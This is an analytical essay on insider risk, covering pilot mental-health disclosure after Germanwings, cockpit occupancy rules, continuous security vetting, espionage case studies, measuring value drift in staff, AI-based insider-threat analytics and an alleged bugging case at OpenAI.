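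The private doctors had the hardest decision, because German law let them break confidentiality if that was the only way to avert an imminent danger but did not explain when a sick pilot counted as one. BEA thinks they probably assumed the co-pilot would stay at home, since they had signed him off work. The doctors and the co-pilot's relatives declined to speak to the investigators, so his diagnosis remains uncertain, though most of the experts consulted thought the evidence was consistent with psychotic depression.

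In Canada, doctors must report a pilot whose condition is likely to endanger flights, and the law protects them from being sued for doing so. Doctors in Israel and Norway have similar duties. A duty like this might have grounded Lubitz, who saw doctors repeatedly. But it might also discourage other pilots from seeing a doctor, and then nobody would learn that they were ill.

### Why the sickest people have most to hide

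Aviation relies on pilots to report their own illnesses between examinations. BEA suggests three reasons why Lubitz did not. His illness may have impaired his judgment, he would have lost a career he had worked hard for, and he could not easily afford to stop flying.

Lubitz owed €60,000 for his training and had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for it. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, the company's insurance would have paid him a single sum of €58,799 and nothing to replace his salary. Most pilots in the Lufthansa group bought extra cover, but Lubitz wrote in a December 2014 email that the note on his medical certificate was making it hard for him to get any. Because of the record of his first illness, he therefore stood to lose more money by admitting to a second.

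When health screening depends on disclosure, people are likely to be least honest about their most serious problems. A pilot who has slept badly for a few nights loses little by mentioning it, but one who is becoming psychotic can expect to lose his job if he reports it. Stricter rules can make this worse, because they give people more reason to hide problems without giving examiners any new information.

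Between 1992 and 1997, an American advisory service took calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and recommended antidepressants, which would have grounded them. About 60 percent said they would refuse the medication and keep flying, another 15 percent planned to fly while taking it secretly, and a quarter intended to take sick leave and get treatment. These pilots were worried enough about their licenses to call, so they may not have been typical.

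Postmortem tests provide better evidence of concealment. A 2003 study identified 61 pilots killed in American civil aviation accidents whose bodies contained traces of a common type of antidepressant. Only seven had ever reported a disqualifying psychological condition to the regulator. The study does not show that depression or medication caused any of the crashes.

### What anonymous surveys add

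Pilots can answer an anonymous survey without risking their licenses. *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts* (Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues, 2016), a Harvard study, surveyed pilots from more than 50 countries online. Of the respondents, 12.6 percent gave answers that suggested depression, and 4.1 percent reported suicidal thoughts. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a systematic review, found estimates of depression among commercial pilots ranging from 1.9 to 12.6 percent. The reviewers suggest that pilots' fear for their careers may explain why they report less depression when they can be identified. The studies also covered different groups of pilots, so the gap between their estimates is not a precise measure of concealment.

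The Harvard figures come from volunteers, who may differ from other pilots. Severely depressed pilots may have been less likely to take part, as the reviewers expect, but pilots who had experienced depression may also have been more interested in the subject. The study also relied on a questionnaire rather than clinical diagnosis. Scarpa, Sventek and colleagues (2017), in *Aerospace medical association letter to the editor*, welcomed the study but called the research on pilots' mental health insufficient. A later French survey, *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025), was also anonymous but recruited through a single pilots' union, so its results cannot be generalized to pilots outside that union.

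Using such answers to find the rare pilot who would deliberately crash a plane has the same base-rate problem as screening for spies. BEA found 12 accidents and incidents worldwide since 1980 in which a crew member had deliberately endangered a flight, might have done so, or had been seriously affected by a mental disorder, although it thinks such events are underreported. If a regulator grounded every pilot who admitted to suicidal thoughts, it would ground about one in 25, and other pilots would learn to hide such thoughts.

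### The two-person cockpit rule

Medical standards for pilots already assume that a second pilot can take over. International guidance aims for no more than one fatal accident caused by medical incapacitation in a billion flying hours. Only about a tenth of a flight is critical, so incapacitation could occur once in 100 million hours without exceeding that target. A second pilot fails to take over at most once in 100 times, which raises the acceptable rate to once in a million hours. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so the acceptable risk for each pilot is 1 percent a year.

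This calculation fails if the sick pilot is trying to crash the plane, because the second pilot may be locked out or overpowered. BEA therefore argued that the acceptable risk for such disorders should be at least 100 times lower, or 0.01 percent a year, though it conceded that this might be hard to achieve.

Three days after the crash, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, published *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), which recommended that airlines keep two authorized people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent safeguard. In practice, a flight attendant would usually go in when a pilot went to the toilet.

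Many pilots disliked the two-person rule. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, complained in its 2016 position paper *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* that regulators had not first assessed the threats and risks in a structured way. One objection was that the cockpit door has to open more often, or stay open longer, while people change places. Australia's regulator later concluded that the practice complicated access to the cockpit and increased the risk of an intruder getting in, according to Australian Aviation's *CASA changes “two in the cockpit” rule*. Another objection was that the rule lets in flight attendants, whom airlines generally screen less closely than pilots.

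Critics also doubted that a second person could stop a determined pilot. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain flew his plane into the ground with the co-pilot beside him. In 1982 a Japan Airlines co-pilot tried to pull the nose up while the captain, who had schizophrenia, pushed the controls forward with both hands. A flight attendant would probably have done no better than either co-pilot.

However, a flight attendant in the cockpit with Lubitz would only have had to open the door, which had a mechanical handle on the inside. Someone was asking to come in more than six minutes before impact, while the plane was still on autopilot. Lubitz might have attacked the attendant, but he might also have abandoned the attempt with someone else there. The two-person rule would probably have given the people on board a reasonable chance.

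EASA relaxed its two-person cockpit recommendation in 2016 after consulting airlines, unions, crew and the public. *Summary of survey results* (EASA, 2016) reports that 86 percent of responses came from individual pilots, so staff also analyzed a weighted group of 268 responses that gave organizations more influence. In that group, 165 considered the measure ineffective or inappropriate and 81 supported it. EASA warned that the results might not be representative, and the survey collected opinions, not records of incidents. A task force led by the agency had found no reported incidents caused by cabin crew in the cockpit.

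From July 2016, airlines could decide for themselves, after assessing the risks, whether to keep the rule requiring two people in the cockpit. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016) described this guidance as "kind of loose". The airline SWISS used this freedom to drop the rule, according to 50SkyShades' *SWISS two persons in the cockpit rule to be abolished*.

In May 2026 EASA reversed its position. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends two authorized people in the cockpit at all times, partly because a pilot who is alone may also collapse. The agency cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is mandatory, and at European airlines that adopted it voluntarily. It concludes that the rule has not created greater risks than it prevents, but gives no incident figures. To address some of the objections, the new guidance says that flight attendants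 need special training and more than a year's experience with the airline, must stay out of the pilots' seats, and should follow procedures that keep the door open only briefly. Airlines can still use an alternative if they show that it is equally safe.

Most airlines worldwide do not require two people in the cockpit, according to Schlappig's *The Two Person Cockpit Rule Saves Lives* (2026). That autumn, a flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain on a flight to Tel Aviv, according to Israeli officials quoted in AFP's *How airlines try to make sure pilots are safe to fly* (2026). Passengers apparently subdued the co-pilot, Bardsley reports in *How can aircraft cockpits be protected from threats from pilots or passengers?* (2026). If these early accounts are right, having a second pilot present did not prevent the attack.

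### Making it easier to admit an illness

After the crash, EASA's task force recommended a psychological evaluation for every airline pilot before they enter service. This would have done little to screen out Lubitz, who passed Lufthansa's selection process a few months before his first depression. The Aerospace Medical Association considers acute psychosis hard to predict and opposes in-depth psychological testing at every routine examination. Such testing could also ground many healthy pilots while they waited for the results.

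The BEA instead recommended follow-up for pilots with a psychiatric history, possibly including regular evaluations by a specialist. This targets a smaller group at higher risk. But a yearly evaluation could have missed Lubitz, whose symptoms returned five months after his last examination. Extra checks also give pilots another reason to hide their history.

Peer-support programs let pilots talk confidentially to trained colleagues. One, the Mayday Foundation, was helping 300 to 400 pilots at German airlines each year and was available to Lubitz, but investigators found no record that he had used it. BEA could not get precise data on how well such programs work, partly because they are confidential. In 2026 EASA listed peer support among the safeguards that address the risk at its source, but gave no figures. These programs probably help pilots with drinking or stress before the problem becomes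 severe, but someone who is losing contact with reality may see no reason to call.

Protecting people's income may make them more honest about their health. The French power company EDF offers nuclear plant staff who become unfit another job at the same pay, and its doctors told BEA that employees feel free to report illness. At the French railway SNCF, train drivers found unfit may lose income, and staff worry more about their medical assessments. This comparison relies on what company doctors and a manager said about their own organizations, so it is suggestive at best. People who love their job may also hide an illness to keep it, even if their income is protected.

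The best evidence supports letting people return to work while they are being treated. Australia has allowed some aviation staff to take antidepressants since 1987. Researchers compared 481 certificate holders who had been prescribed antidepressants with a similar group who had not been. The group prescribed antidepressants had 18 accidents and 113 less serious incidents, compared with 15 and 131 in the other group. The differences were not statistically significant, though with so few accidents the study could have missed a modest increase in risk.

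In the United States, specially trained examiners can assess pilots who want to keep flying while taking one of four approved antidepressants, as *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* explains. But the American rules that BEA described excluded anyone taking these drugs who had a history of psychosis or suicidal thoughts, so Lubitz would not have qualified. The policy helps pilots with milder depression, but those with the most serious illnesses still have a reason to hide them.

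BEA wanted regulators to adopt its recommendations together, and warned that adopting only some could be counterproductive. For example, if doctors had to report sick pilots but the pilots' income wasn't protected, seeing a doctor would become a greater financial risk for pilots.

### Health and access at AI companies

An engineer who handles model weights does not need a medical certificate, as a pilot does, but she could have a similar incentive to hide an illness. If she loses access to the company's best models after admitting to a breakdown, she may also lose her project, a promotion or unvested shares. A mandatory health questionnaire would then mostly identify people with minor problems, because people with serious ones would have more reason to hide them.

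A company could promise in advance that anyone who gives up sensitive access for health reasons will keep their pay and shares, get other worthwhile work and have a clear way to regain access. It could also suspend access routinely during holidays and changes of project, so that a suspension would not reveal an illness. Staff would need a confidential adviser who has no say over their access, and would need to know exactly what kind of danger would make the adviser break confidence. The evidence for these measures comes from other industries, so a company would have to check whether its own staff trusted the measures enough to use them.

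Executives are harder to reassure, because no other job would give a chief executive the same power. A board could agree in advance who would take over during an illness and how the executive would return, but one who feels indispensable may still hide the illness. For acts that take only minutes, such as copying model weights, joint approval is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting they are unwell. The second person can prevent the harm by refusing, without having to struggle for the controls as a co-pilot might.

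## Continuous evaluation and the detection of value drift

After an organization has checked someone, that person can fall ill, and their circumstances, conduct or values can also change. Their circumstances change when they divorce, fall into debt or marry someone with family abroad. Their conduct changes when they start opening files unrelated to their work or ignoring security rules. Their values change when they come to want different things, or become willing to do what they would once have refused to do.

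Continuous evaluation, the practice of rechecking people after clearing them, detects changes in circumstances much better than changes in values. A divorce or a debt usually leaves a record, and odd conduct often leaves a computer log or a witness, but a change of values may leave no trace until the person acts on it.

### How continuous vetting works

For decades the US government reinvestigated cleared people at fixed intervals. By 2017 the interval was six years for a Top Secret clearance and ten for a Secret one (Jones, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*). If someone went bankrupt a month after a reinvestigation, officials might not find out for years. The government has now mostly replaced these reinvestigations with continuous vetting.

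The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, automatically checks enrolled people against criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records, according to its *Continuous Vetting*. A match produces an alert, and staff decide whether it is valid and serious enough to pursue. If it is, investigators gather the facts and an adjudicator decides whether the person keeps their clearance. The agency may help the person fix the problem instead of suspending them. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* reports that an alert in 2021 revealed a fugitive warrant for attempted murder.

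Cleared people must also report foreign contacts and certain other changes themselves, and Jones notes that the automated checks do not remove this duty. Self-reporting can reveal things that no database contains, such as a new friend at a foreign embassy. But the people with the most serious problems have the most reason not to report them, as with pilots and their health.

DCSA lists seven kinds of alert, covering terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, crime, credit, public records and eligibility. These mostly concern a person's circumstances and some conduct outside work, and none measures what the person wants or believes. An employer has to notice odd behavior at work through its own monitoring and staff.

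### What the alerts have achieved

DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) puts the number of federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting at about 4.18 million. By mid-2026 agencies had enrolled 78 percent of the vetted workforce, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform. Agencies enrolled people in national security positions first, so most of the people not yet enrolled hold other jobs. Only 54 percent of people in "public trust" posts, who could damage confidence in government but not national security, were enrolled, although the council had planned to finish enrolling them by September 2025.

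The Performance Accountability Council reported that the system produces about 1.13 new alerts requiring action per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. An alert is not a finding of wrongdoing. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problems three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. The three-year estimate is plausible, because a problem that arises at a random time between checks six years apart would go undetected for three years on average. The same reasoning gives five years for checks ten years apart, so the seven-year estimate may be too high, unless reinvestigations often ran late.

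Finding problems earlier is useful only if someone follows them up. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), testimony from Congress's audit office, reports that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 per quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in mid-2025. Jones, who measured the bars on a government chart, estimates that new actionable alerts had fallen to about 50,000 per quarter by early 2026. Even so, the number of unfinished follow-up investigations rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison 2026) reports contractors' complaints that unresolved alerts stop employees moving to new jobs.

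The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because planned improvements to continuous vetting are late. An agency can also know about a concern and leave the person in place. In September 2026 an inspector general reported that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The Department of Homeland Security disputes that the employees held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting.

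### When spies decide to spy

Continuous vetting makes sense only if people become dangerous after they are hired. Since the 1980s, PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research center on personnel security, has collected cases of espionage by Americans. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people who committed espionage-related offenses, including 67 who began between 1990 and 2015.

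That is fewer than three known offenders a year. At the reported rate, 4.18 million enrolled people would produce about 189,000 alerts a year. Even if each offender had set off an alert, only about one alert in 70,000 would have concerned one of them. The ratio is only a rough guide, because some of the 67 had no clearance and others like them have surely escaped discovery. But it suggests that continuous vetting mostly finds debts and arrests, and that any given alert is unlikely to concern a spy.

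The most direct evidence about spies' intentions comes from Project Slammer, a separate government study in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 convicted offenders in prison. According to Fischer in *Espionage*, none had taken a position of trust intending to spy. The psychiatrist David Charney similarly found that people whom officials had rightly judged trustworthy sometimes became spies later, according to NOIR4USA.

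Slammer's result is probably too neat, because convicted spies may prefer to remember themselves as loyal people who went wrong, and the project could interview only those who had been caught and were willing to talk.

PERSEREC's figures provide some indirect support. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* analyzed a later version of the database, with 148 cases up to 1998. About 42 percent of the civilian spies began at 40 or older, when most had presumably been working for years. Among military spies, 47 percent began before they were 25, so they must have begun soon after they were cleared. Overall, 62 percent volunteered, usually by contacting a foreign government, so a check for foreign recruiters would have missed most of the spies at the start.

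A late decision to spy does not prove that the person's values had changed. Herbig found that money was a motive for 28 percent of those who began spying after 1990, and divided loyalties for 22 percent. Someone who sells secrets to pay a debt may have lost a scruple, or may never have had one but not needed the money until then. The cases show that people who pass a check can betray their employer years later, but they seldom show whether those people's values changed.

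### The critical path and its missing comparison

In a 2015 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers described how such a betrayal develops. Their "critical path" begins with predispositions, such as a psychiatric condition, poor social skills or a history of breaking rules. Stress follows, perhaps from a divorce, a debt or a missed promotion. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues, the organization ignores the behavior or handles it badly, and a harmful act may come next.

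Suppose an engineer with a long record of feuding with managers loses a promotion. He begins to argue with colleagues and to download files he doesn't need. His manager either ignores this behavior or humiliates him in public, and he steals the files. On this account, the company could have prevented the theft at several points, including by treating him better.

Heuer gives a similar explanation in *The Insider Espionage Threat*. An insider needs an opportunity, a motive, a way to overcome inhibitions such as loyalty or fear, and a trigger that pushes stress past the breaking point. Heuer also concedes that many people, perhaps most, go through such stress at some time, and that stable people usually cope with it.

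The main objection to the critical path model is that it came from known offenders, like the research on computer saboteurs that Schouten cites, so it can't show how often people under stress become offenders. To find that out, researchers would have to follow a large group of employees with similar histories, nearly all of whom would never do anything wrong. Comparisons with ordinary staff are rare and can mislead. Fischer reports that 39 percent of the spies had foreign relatives, a substantially higher share than among cleared people in general, but in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment.

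The critical path can still be useful to managers, but it supports early help better than early exclusion, because managers don't need to predict betrayal to justify helping someone. Offering counseling to 100 employees who are going through a divorce does little harm to the 99 or more who were never dangerous. Taking away their access would punish them for a private misfortune and give the next employee a reason to hide one.

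### How Hanssen and Montes stayed hidden

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets to the Soviet Union in 1979. He stopped and started several times before the FBI arrested him in February 2001, almost 22 years after he began. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that he escaped detection mainly because the FBI's internal security was weak, not because he was unusually clever. The FBI never gave him a polygraph. He put some of the money into a bank account in his own name. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, raised suspicions about him in 1990 without result. Investigators spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer instead. The FBI identified Hanssen after buying material from a Russian source.

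Modern record checks might have picked up Hanssen's cash deposits, but they would have found much less on Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She acted out of opposition to American policy in Latin America and took no payment beyond her expenses. She memorized documents at work and typed them up at home, so no papers went missing. She passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague reported concerns about her in 1996, but a security officer interviewed her and found too little to continue.

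Montes is also an exception to Slammer's finding, because Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984 and she was already working for Cuba when she joined the agency the next year. Her values did not drift during her 16 years there, so monitoring for change could not have exposed her.

Most of the spies in Fischer's data had much shorter careers. The authorities caught 26 percent at their first attempt and 47 percent within a year, while 33 of the 148 lasted five years or more. These figures cover only people who were eventually caught, so they understate how long a careful spy can last.

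### How long it would take to measure drift

Unlike spying, which is a definite act, value drift may involve no crime, secret or moment of decision. Even with a good test, a company would need a long time to distinguish slow drift from chance variation.

Suppose a company could score a person's values once a year. Mood, wording and luck make each score vary around the person's true position with a standard deviation of one point, so about two-thirds of scores fall within one point of it. The person's values drift by 0.1 points a year. The company treats a change as real only if it is at least twice its standard error, the typical size of a change produced by noise alone.

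If the company compares one early score with one late score, both contain noise, and the standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.41 points. The change has to reach 2.83 points, which takes 28 years at 0.1 points a year. Averaging *k* independent tests at each end reduces the standard error to √(2/*k*), so the wait is:

**years needed = 2√(2/*k*) / 0.1**

| Tests averaged at each end | Standard error of the difference | Years needed |
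|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 14 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 7 |

The table assumes that all the tests at each end of the period take place at about the same time. Tests taken in the same week would reflect the same mood, so 16 of them would be less informative than the formula implies. If the company tested once a year and compared the average of the first four scores with the average of the last four, the 14 years would be counted from the middle of the first group to the middle of the last, and the testing would take about 17 years in all. Fitting a straight line through every yearly score would take about 16 years.

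Even after that wait, the test would miss about half of the people drifting at this rate, because their average change would only just reach the threshold. Of 1,000 people whose values had not changed, about 23 would seem to have drifted in the worrying direction. Someone who drifted faster, by a full point each year, would reach the threshold in less than three years. But colleagues are also least likely to notice slow drift, and few people stay in one job for 14 years.

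### Drift and legitimate change

The calculation assumes a test that does not exist. Psychologists can measure broad values with questionnaires, but they have no agreed scale for how willing someone is to release a dangerous model or deceive a board. Someone who knows the purpose of a yearly test can also repeat last year's answers. People whose values have drifted without their noticing may pass without lying, because they can still endorse "safety" after lowering their standard for what counts as safe.

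The evaluators can change too. If everyone at a company slowly becomes more tolerant of risk, a reviewer who compares an engineer with her colleagues will find nothing unusual about her, and may instead be concerned about someone else who has kept their original standards.

Some changes in values are improvements. Suppose a researcher joins a company believing that it should publish its model weights, and changes her mind after tests show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Her values score might change a lot in a year, but the company should want staff who respond to evidence like this. If it treated every change as suspicious, it would punish people for learning and encourage them to hide changes in their views.

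Drift differs from legitimate change in how the person came to the new view, and the view may be right or wrong in either case. A change is legitimate if the person has examined it, can give reasons that she would previously have recognized as relevant, and is open about it with the people who rely on her. Drift happens through small steps that nobody examines as a whole, often in a direction that suits the person's interests. A safety researcher who accepts one exception after another has drifted if she never asks whether she would have accepted them all at once.

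An interviewer could ask someone whose views have changed when she changed her mind, what persuaded her, what would change it back, and whether she would accept the same argument from a competitor. A change she announced before it benefited her is more reassuring than one she explained afterward. These questions help, but a clever person can come up with good reasons for a convenient conclusion, and people who sincerely changed their minds may struggle to explain why.

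### Partial remedies

People can commit themselves in writing before they come under pressure. A new head of safety could list the test results that would make her refuse to approve a release, and the evidence that would justify changing the list. If she later approves a release that the list rules out, she and the board have something definite to discuss. The list cannot stop her from changing her mind, just as Anthropic's earlier commitment on unsafe models did not stop the company from withdrawing it, but it does make the change visible. The list can also become outdated, so she needs a way to revise it openly, preferably when no release is waiting for approval.

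A fixed set of old cases can help a company detect drift in the evaluators themselves. The company could remove the dates and outcomes from these cases and mix them with new ones each year. If reviewers now approve cases that their predecessors rejected, their standard has changed. The company would then have to find out whether reviewers had learned something or merely grown used to the risk. It would also need to replace cases that reviewers recognize.

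Outside reviewers are less exposed to the company's culture, so they can ask about assumptions that employees no longer notice. Their values may still drift if they depend on the company for fees, information or future work. A reviewer who sees only the cases that executives choose will miss the exceptions that matter most.

Tracking decisions is more promising than tracking attitudes, because decisions are harder to fake and many jobs produce a lot of them. Suppose a manager handles 200 requests a year to bypass a security rule. She approves 20 of them in her first year and 40 in her fifth. Her approval rate has risen from 10 to 20 percent, a change of about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It might have taken decades to get such a clear result from an attitude test.

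The approval rate might have risen because staff learned to submit only reasonable requests, or because the rule became too strict for new kinds of work. The company should have someone compare similar requests from both years before asking the manager to explain. AI systems that monitor trusted staff could make such records easier to review, but a manager who knew which decisions were counted could still approve exceptions informally.

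This method works worst for executives, who make few decisions and rarely face the same one twice. A chief executive might approve four major releases in two years, too few for any statistical test. A board could instead require the executive to write down the reasons for each approval and the strongest argument against it before approving, and have outsiders read the whole series every year. The outsiders might notice that each decision relied on an exception made in the one before. Directors could easily miss this pattern if they approved the decisions months apart.

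## AI systems that monitor trusted staff

Many large employers use insider-threat analytics, programs that search computer records for signs that someone is misusing their access. These programs can check every download, approval and message that staff produce, which no manager could do. They track what people do on the employer's own systems, whereas government record checks mostly find debts and arrests outside work. Some newer programs use language models.

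### How the analytics work

The employer first collects records of logins, files opened or copied, emails, websites visited, devices plugged in and sometimes doors opened. The software then works out what is normal for each person and for people in similar jobs.

Suppose an engineer usually opens about 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and one day she opens 90. That is five standard deviations above her own average. If her teammates average 80 files a day with a standard deviation of 30, it is only a third of a standard deviation above theirs. Comparing her with her personal baseline shows that her behavior has changed, while comparing her with the peer baseline suggests that the change may be harmless. Someone who has just joined has no personal baseline yet, so only the peer baseline is available.

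Next, the software gives each day an anomaly score. Simple systems use distances like these. Language-model detectors use prediction instead, as *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) explains. The software writes out each day's activity as text, trains a model on the days of workers with no recorded misuse, and scores each new day by how badly the model predicts its text. The score is the average of −log *p* over all the pieces of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave each piece. For a piece given a probability of 50 percent, −log *p* is 0.7, and for one given 1 percent, it is 4.6.

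The software ranks the scores and turns the highest into alerts. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new project, and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator.

### Unusual behavior and harmful behavior

An anomaly score measures how unusual a day's activity was, not how harmful it was. A researcher who copies a huge dataset at two in the morning may have a deadline. Ana Montes memorized documents her job entitled her to read, so her computer activity might have looked ordinary. A patient thief can also shift the baseline used to judge what is normal. If it updates every week and he copies 2 percent more files each week, he will be copying twice as many after 35 weeks without any sudden jump.

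Angdembay warns that an alert "is not evidence of misconduct", and found that scores partly reflect who a worker is. Each day's text included a profile of the worker, with details such as their place in the organization and simulated personality. The model predicted some profiles badly, which raised those workers' scores regardless of what they did. Scoring only the behavior worked much better.

The table uses the same kind of accuracy index as the polygraph example. Here the index is the chance that a day of misuse scores higher than an ordinary day. The last column applies the index to a company with 5,000 ordinary employees.

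| What the score counts | Chance that the day of misuse scores higher | Ordinary employees who would outscore the insider, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and behavior | 66.3% | 1,685 |
| Profile only | 46.4% | 2,680 |
| Behavior only | 84.3% | 785 |

These averages include days of misuse that look entirely normal, and a blatant theft would rank much higher. But even with the best of the three scores, an analyst who starts at the top of the list could spend weeks investigating innocent people.

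To test whether the model's inner workings could explain an alert, Angdembay removed the internal patterns that were most active on days of misuse. The model then predicted behavior less well, but the effect was no greater on days of misuse than on normal days. An analyst would therefore be wrong to treat those patterns as a sign of bad intent.

### Why simulated companies make detection look easier

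Employers rarely share real logs, so most researchers use the CERT datasets, which Carnegie Mellon University created by simulating a company's activity and adding scripted insiders. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one widely used version has 1,000 employees and nearly 33 million recorded activities over about a year and a half. Of these, 7,316 are abnormal activities by 70 insiders.

Flynt (2026) reports in *OrgForge-IT* that existing detectors average an F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT dataset. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the detector flags, and 1 is perfect. On ChimeraLog, a newer dataset in which language models play the employees, the average falls to 0.83. Like CERT, ChimeraLog is simulated, so scores in a real company could be lower still.

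One reason is that 7 percent of the simulated staff are insiders, far more than any employer would expect. A detector that catches 99 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 69 insiders and nine innocent people among CERT's 1,000 employees, so 88 percent of its alerts would be correct. In a company of 5,000 with one insider, the same detector would flag about 50 innocent people, and only about 2 percent of its alerts would be correct.

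The simulated logs are also tidier than real ones. CERT has no workplace chat and no records of proposed code changes, which in real companies contain a lot of unusual but harmless activity. Its insiders follow a script and cannot adapt to the detector. Researchers also know who the insiders are, whereas a real company may train its detector on the logs of a thief it has not caught.

Language models have not removed these problems. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested language models on log messages written by a language model, 1 percent of which contained threats. Threats are much rarer in CERT, where only about 0.02 percent of recorded activities are abnormal. A model may also recognize a threat more easily when a model wrote it. Flynt tested ten language models on 51 simulated days and found that some with identical accuracy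 in their final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms.

One published result gives a rough idea of the workload. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) describes a detector trained on normal behavior from CERT, and Flynt gives its accuracy as 96.61 percent. If the detector judged each of 5,000 employees once a day and all its errors were false alerts, it would raise about 170 false alerts a day. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewing them would occupy seven full-time analysts. The true number could be higher or lower, because the accuracy figure also counts missed insiders.

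The company could review only the 20 highest scores, but it would then miss any insider outside the most unusual 0.4 percent of staff that day.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The October 2026 case at OpenAI suggests that logs are more useful once somebody knows what to look for. This account describes allegations, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

The first discovery was the recorder, which staff found behind the conference-room television on September 30. Its contents were encrypted, and OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere had filmed the engineer near the room about six times that month, as ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported. OpenAI then installed a camera,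 which filmed him entering the room and looking behind the television on October 5. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives October 5 as the date the device was planted, but staff had found it five days earlier.

Logs then provided evidence about the preceding weeks. From mid-August to mid-September, the engineer allegedly asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. In late September, someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife submitted prompts about building, hiding and remotely accessing a recorder. Prosecutors link the account to him because it shared identifiers with his own. OpenAI says it used its AI models to understand the device and where it came from.

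Prosecutors have since alleged that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, some with AI-generated transcripts, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Mariella Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

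As far as is publicly known, no system stopped any of this, and neither the questions about executives' meetings nor his visits to the room prompted anyone to intervene. That is understandable, because employees presumably ask such tools about meeting rooms all the time. After staff found the recorder, investigators could focus on the few people who had been near the room, which made the same questions much stronger evidence.

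The chatbot prompts were a clearer warning, but they came from a relative's account, which an employer would not normally be entitled to read. Prosecutors have not named the chatbot. If an AI company searched its customers' conversations for signs of disloyal staff, it would be monitoring the public too. A door that opened only for authorized people might have been a better safeguard and would not have required reading anyone's messages.

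The Department of Justice charged the engineer with intercepting conversations. He faces no espionage charge, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). His trial is set for January 20, 2027. On November 24, the judge who first kept him in custody approved his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors reply that their investigation is not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). They have asked a court to return him to custody.

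### What monitoring costs

The most serious harm to an individual is a false accusation. Between 1999 and 2015, Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over missing money, relying on an accounting system called Horizon that turned out to be faulty. Courts believed the software's records over the people who disputed them, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. The case shows how hard it can be to challenge a computer record, though Horizon was not an insider-threat detector.

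A detector can also flag the victim of an attack as a suspect. In one of Flynt's scenarios, an outsider tricks an employee over the phone and then logs in as that employee. The stronger language models cleared the employee, while the weaker ones detected the attack but misclassified the victim's role.

Monitoring can also make staff trust their employer less, which would make them less likely to report their own problems. In 2022 the psychologist Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but found that it slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive. Most of this research concerns productivity, and staff may accept closer monitoring when they can see that it protects something dangerous.

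The effect on dissent is harder to measure. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Edward Snowden's documents exposed mass surveillance in 2013. This suggests that people avoid even lawful reading when they think someone is watching, though employees may respond differently from Wikipedia readers.

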